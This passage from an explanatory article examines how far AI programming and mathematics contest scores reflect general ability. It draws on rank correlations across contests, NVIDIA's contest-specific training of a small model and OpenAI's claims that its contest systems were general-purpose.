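The agents may still be useful at work. Their success rate doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. OpenAI would probably not pay for that if the agents could only solve contest puzzles. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), its first report on the subject, that it had built an automated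 "research intern" for well-defined tasks, but that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Scores that rise together

Researchers can also rank many models on two tests and see whether the rankings agree. The programming results of Ficek and colleagues allow a small comparison of this kind. They tested their own two models and eight others on the 2025 IOI, the 2025 ICPC and LiveCodeBench Pro, scoring single attempts.

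Across those eight models, the rank correlation is about 0.95 between the IOI and LiveCodeBench Pro, and about 0.86 between the IOI and the ICPC. An IOI score is therefore a good guide to how a model will rank in other programming contests. The same was true of the mathematics contests that MathArena compared in 2025. But all these comparisons are between contests, and LiveCodeBench Pro takes some of its problems from the IOI and ICPC.

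To test whether contest success carries over to other work, researchers would have to compare the same models' contest scores with their results on jobs like OpenAI's. They would also have to account for release date, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, and almost any two tests would correlate strongly in a sample that runs from 2024 to 2026. Comparing models released within a few months of one another would be more revealing. If the models that did better in contests usually did better on the jobs too, contest scores would help an employer choose between models of similar age.

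### Training for the contest

A correlation like this can stop holding once developers start training for the contest. In NVIDIA's programming paper, such training more than doubled a small model's score on the 2025 IOI. The model, Nemotron-3-Nano, initially scored 21.7% with single attempts. NVIDIA collected 22,000 contest problems and had a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, write 1.2 million worked solutions for the small model to imitate, which raised the score to 46.7%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded programs that passed every test, then raised it to 48.5%.

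Contamination doesn't explain the gain, because Ficek and colleagues removed the test problems and any close copies they found from the training data. The small model had learned to solve contest problems it hadn't seen. It also improved on other contests, from 16.9% to 51.0% on the ICPC problems and from 17.6% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench Pro. The new scores are a fair measure of skill at contest programming.

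Contest scores are less useful as a sign of other abilities. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general model from the same company with about 18 times as many parameters, scored 45.5% on the IOI problems before any of this training. The trained small model scored slightly higher, but few people would expect it to match the larger one at summarising a contract or finding a fault in an unfamiliar codebase, because its extra training contained only contest problems. The gap of nearly 24 points between the two models before the training probably did reflect a difference in general ability, and that difference may well have remained after the training eliminated the gap in scores.

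The larger model's score rose much less with contest training, to 50.7%. The model already had more of the skills that the training develops, so its original score was probably a better sign of what it could do elsewhere. NVIDIA trained another version for its live run at the 2026 IOI and used the 2025 problems to choose the settings. That version outscored the top student.

NVIDIA could find out how narrow the improvement is by testing the small model on unrelated tasks before and after contest training, such as fixing bugs in real software, writing mathematical proofs and answering chemistry questions. If the scores rose on all of them, contest training would have taught the model something general, perhaps how to check its own reasoning, and a high IOI score would still be a fair sign of wider ability. If the scores stayed the same, the 27-point gain on the IOI would reflect better contest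 programming and little else. The scores might even fall, since training a model heavily on one kind of task can make it worse at others. Ficek and colleagues report results only for programming contests and warn that their findings may not generalise beyond them.

Teams can prepare for research tests in this way too. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team told Castelvecchi that the team asked mathematicians for practice problems before First Proof's June test and received 30 within days. The practice was legitimate, and the problems came from many areas of mathematics, so it may have helped the system with research more broadly. It could still account for some of ProofCouncil's lead over ChatGPT alone.

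### OpenAI's claim to generality

OpenAI says its contest results didn't depend on training of this kind. It describes the system that scored 35 points at the 2025 IMO as a general-purpose reasoning model, and says it didn't train its ICPC models specifically for that contest. If so, these models' scores are better evidence of general ability than the scores of NVIDIA's small model.

Even if a company didn't build a special model for the ICPC, it could still have included thousands of programming problems in the training of a general one. OpenAI hasn't published the training data for either system, so outsiders can't tell how much the models were trained on contest problems.

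There is some indirect evidence that contest success carries over to other work. GPT-5, already an ordinary commercial product, solved 11 of the 12 ICPC problems. OpenAI had also compared a specialised system with a more general model on the 2024 IOI. The specialised system, o1-ioi, had extra training in programming and a selection method that engineers had designed by hand, but it fell short of a bronze medal under the contest's submission limit. The later o3 passed the gold cutoff without that specialised design. Since o3 was also a newer and stronger model, the comparison shows that a general model could succeed without the specialised design, but not that the design was useless.

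The most persuasive evidence is the range of things a single later model can do. GPT-6 Astra earned a perfect IOI score and also produced results on First Proof's research problems and the open Erdős problems. A model that had only practised for contests would be very unlikely to do all three. This makes OpenAI's account of its 2025 systems more believable, but it isn't direct evidence about them, because the company could have changed its methods in between. OpenAI could provide that evidence by publishing their scores before and after each stage of training, as NVIDIA did, including scores on some tasks unrelated to contests.
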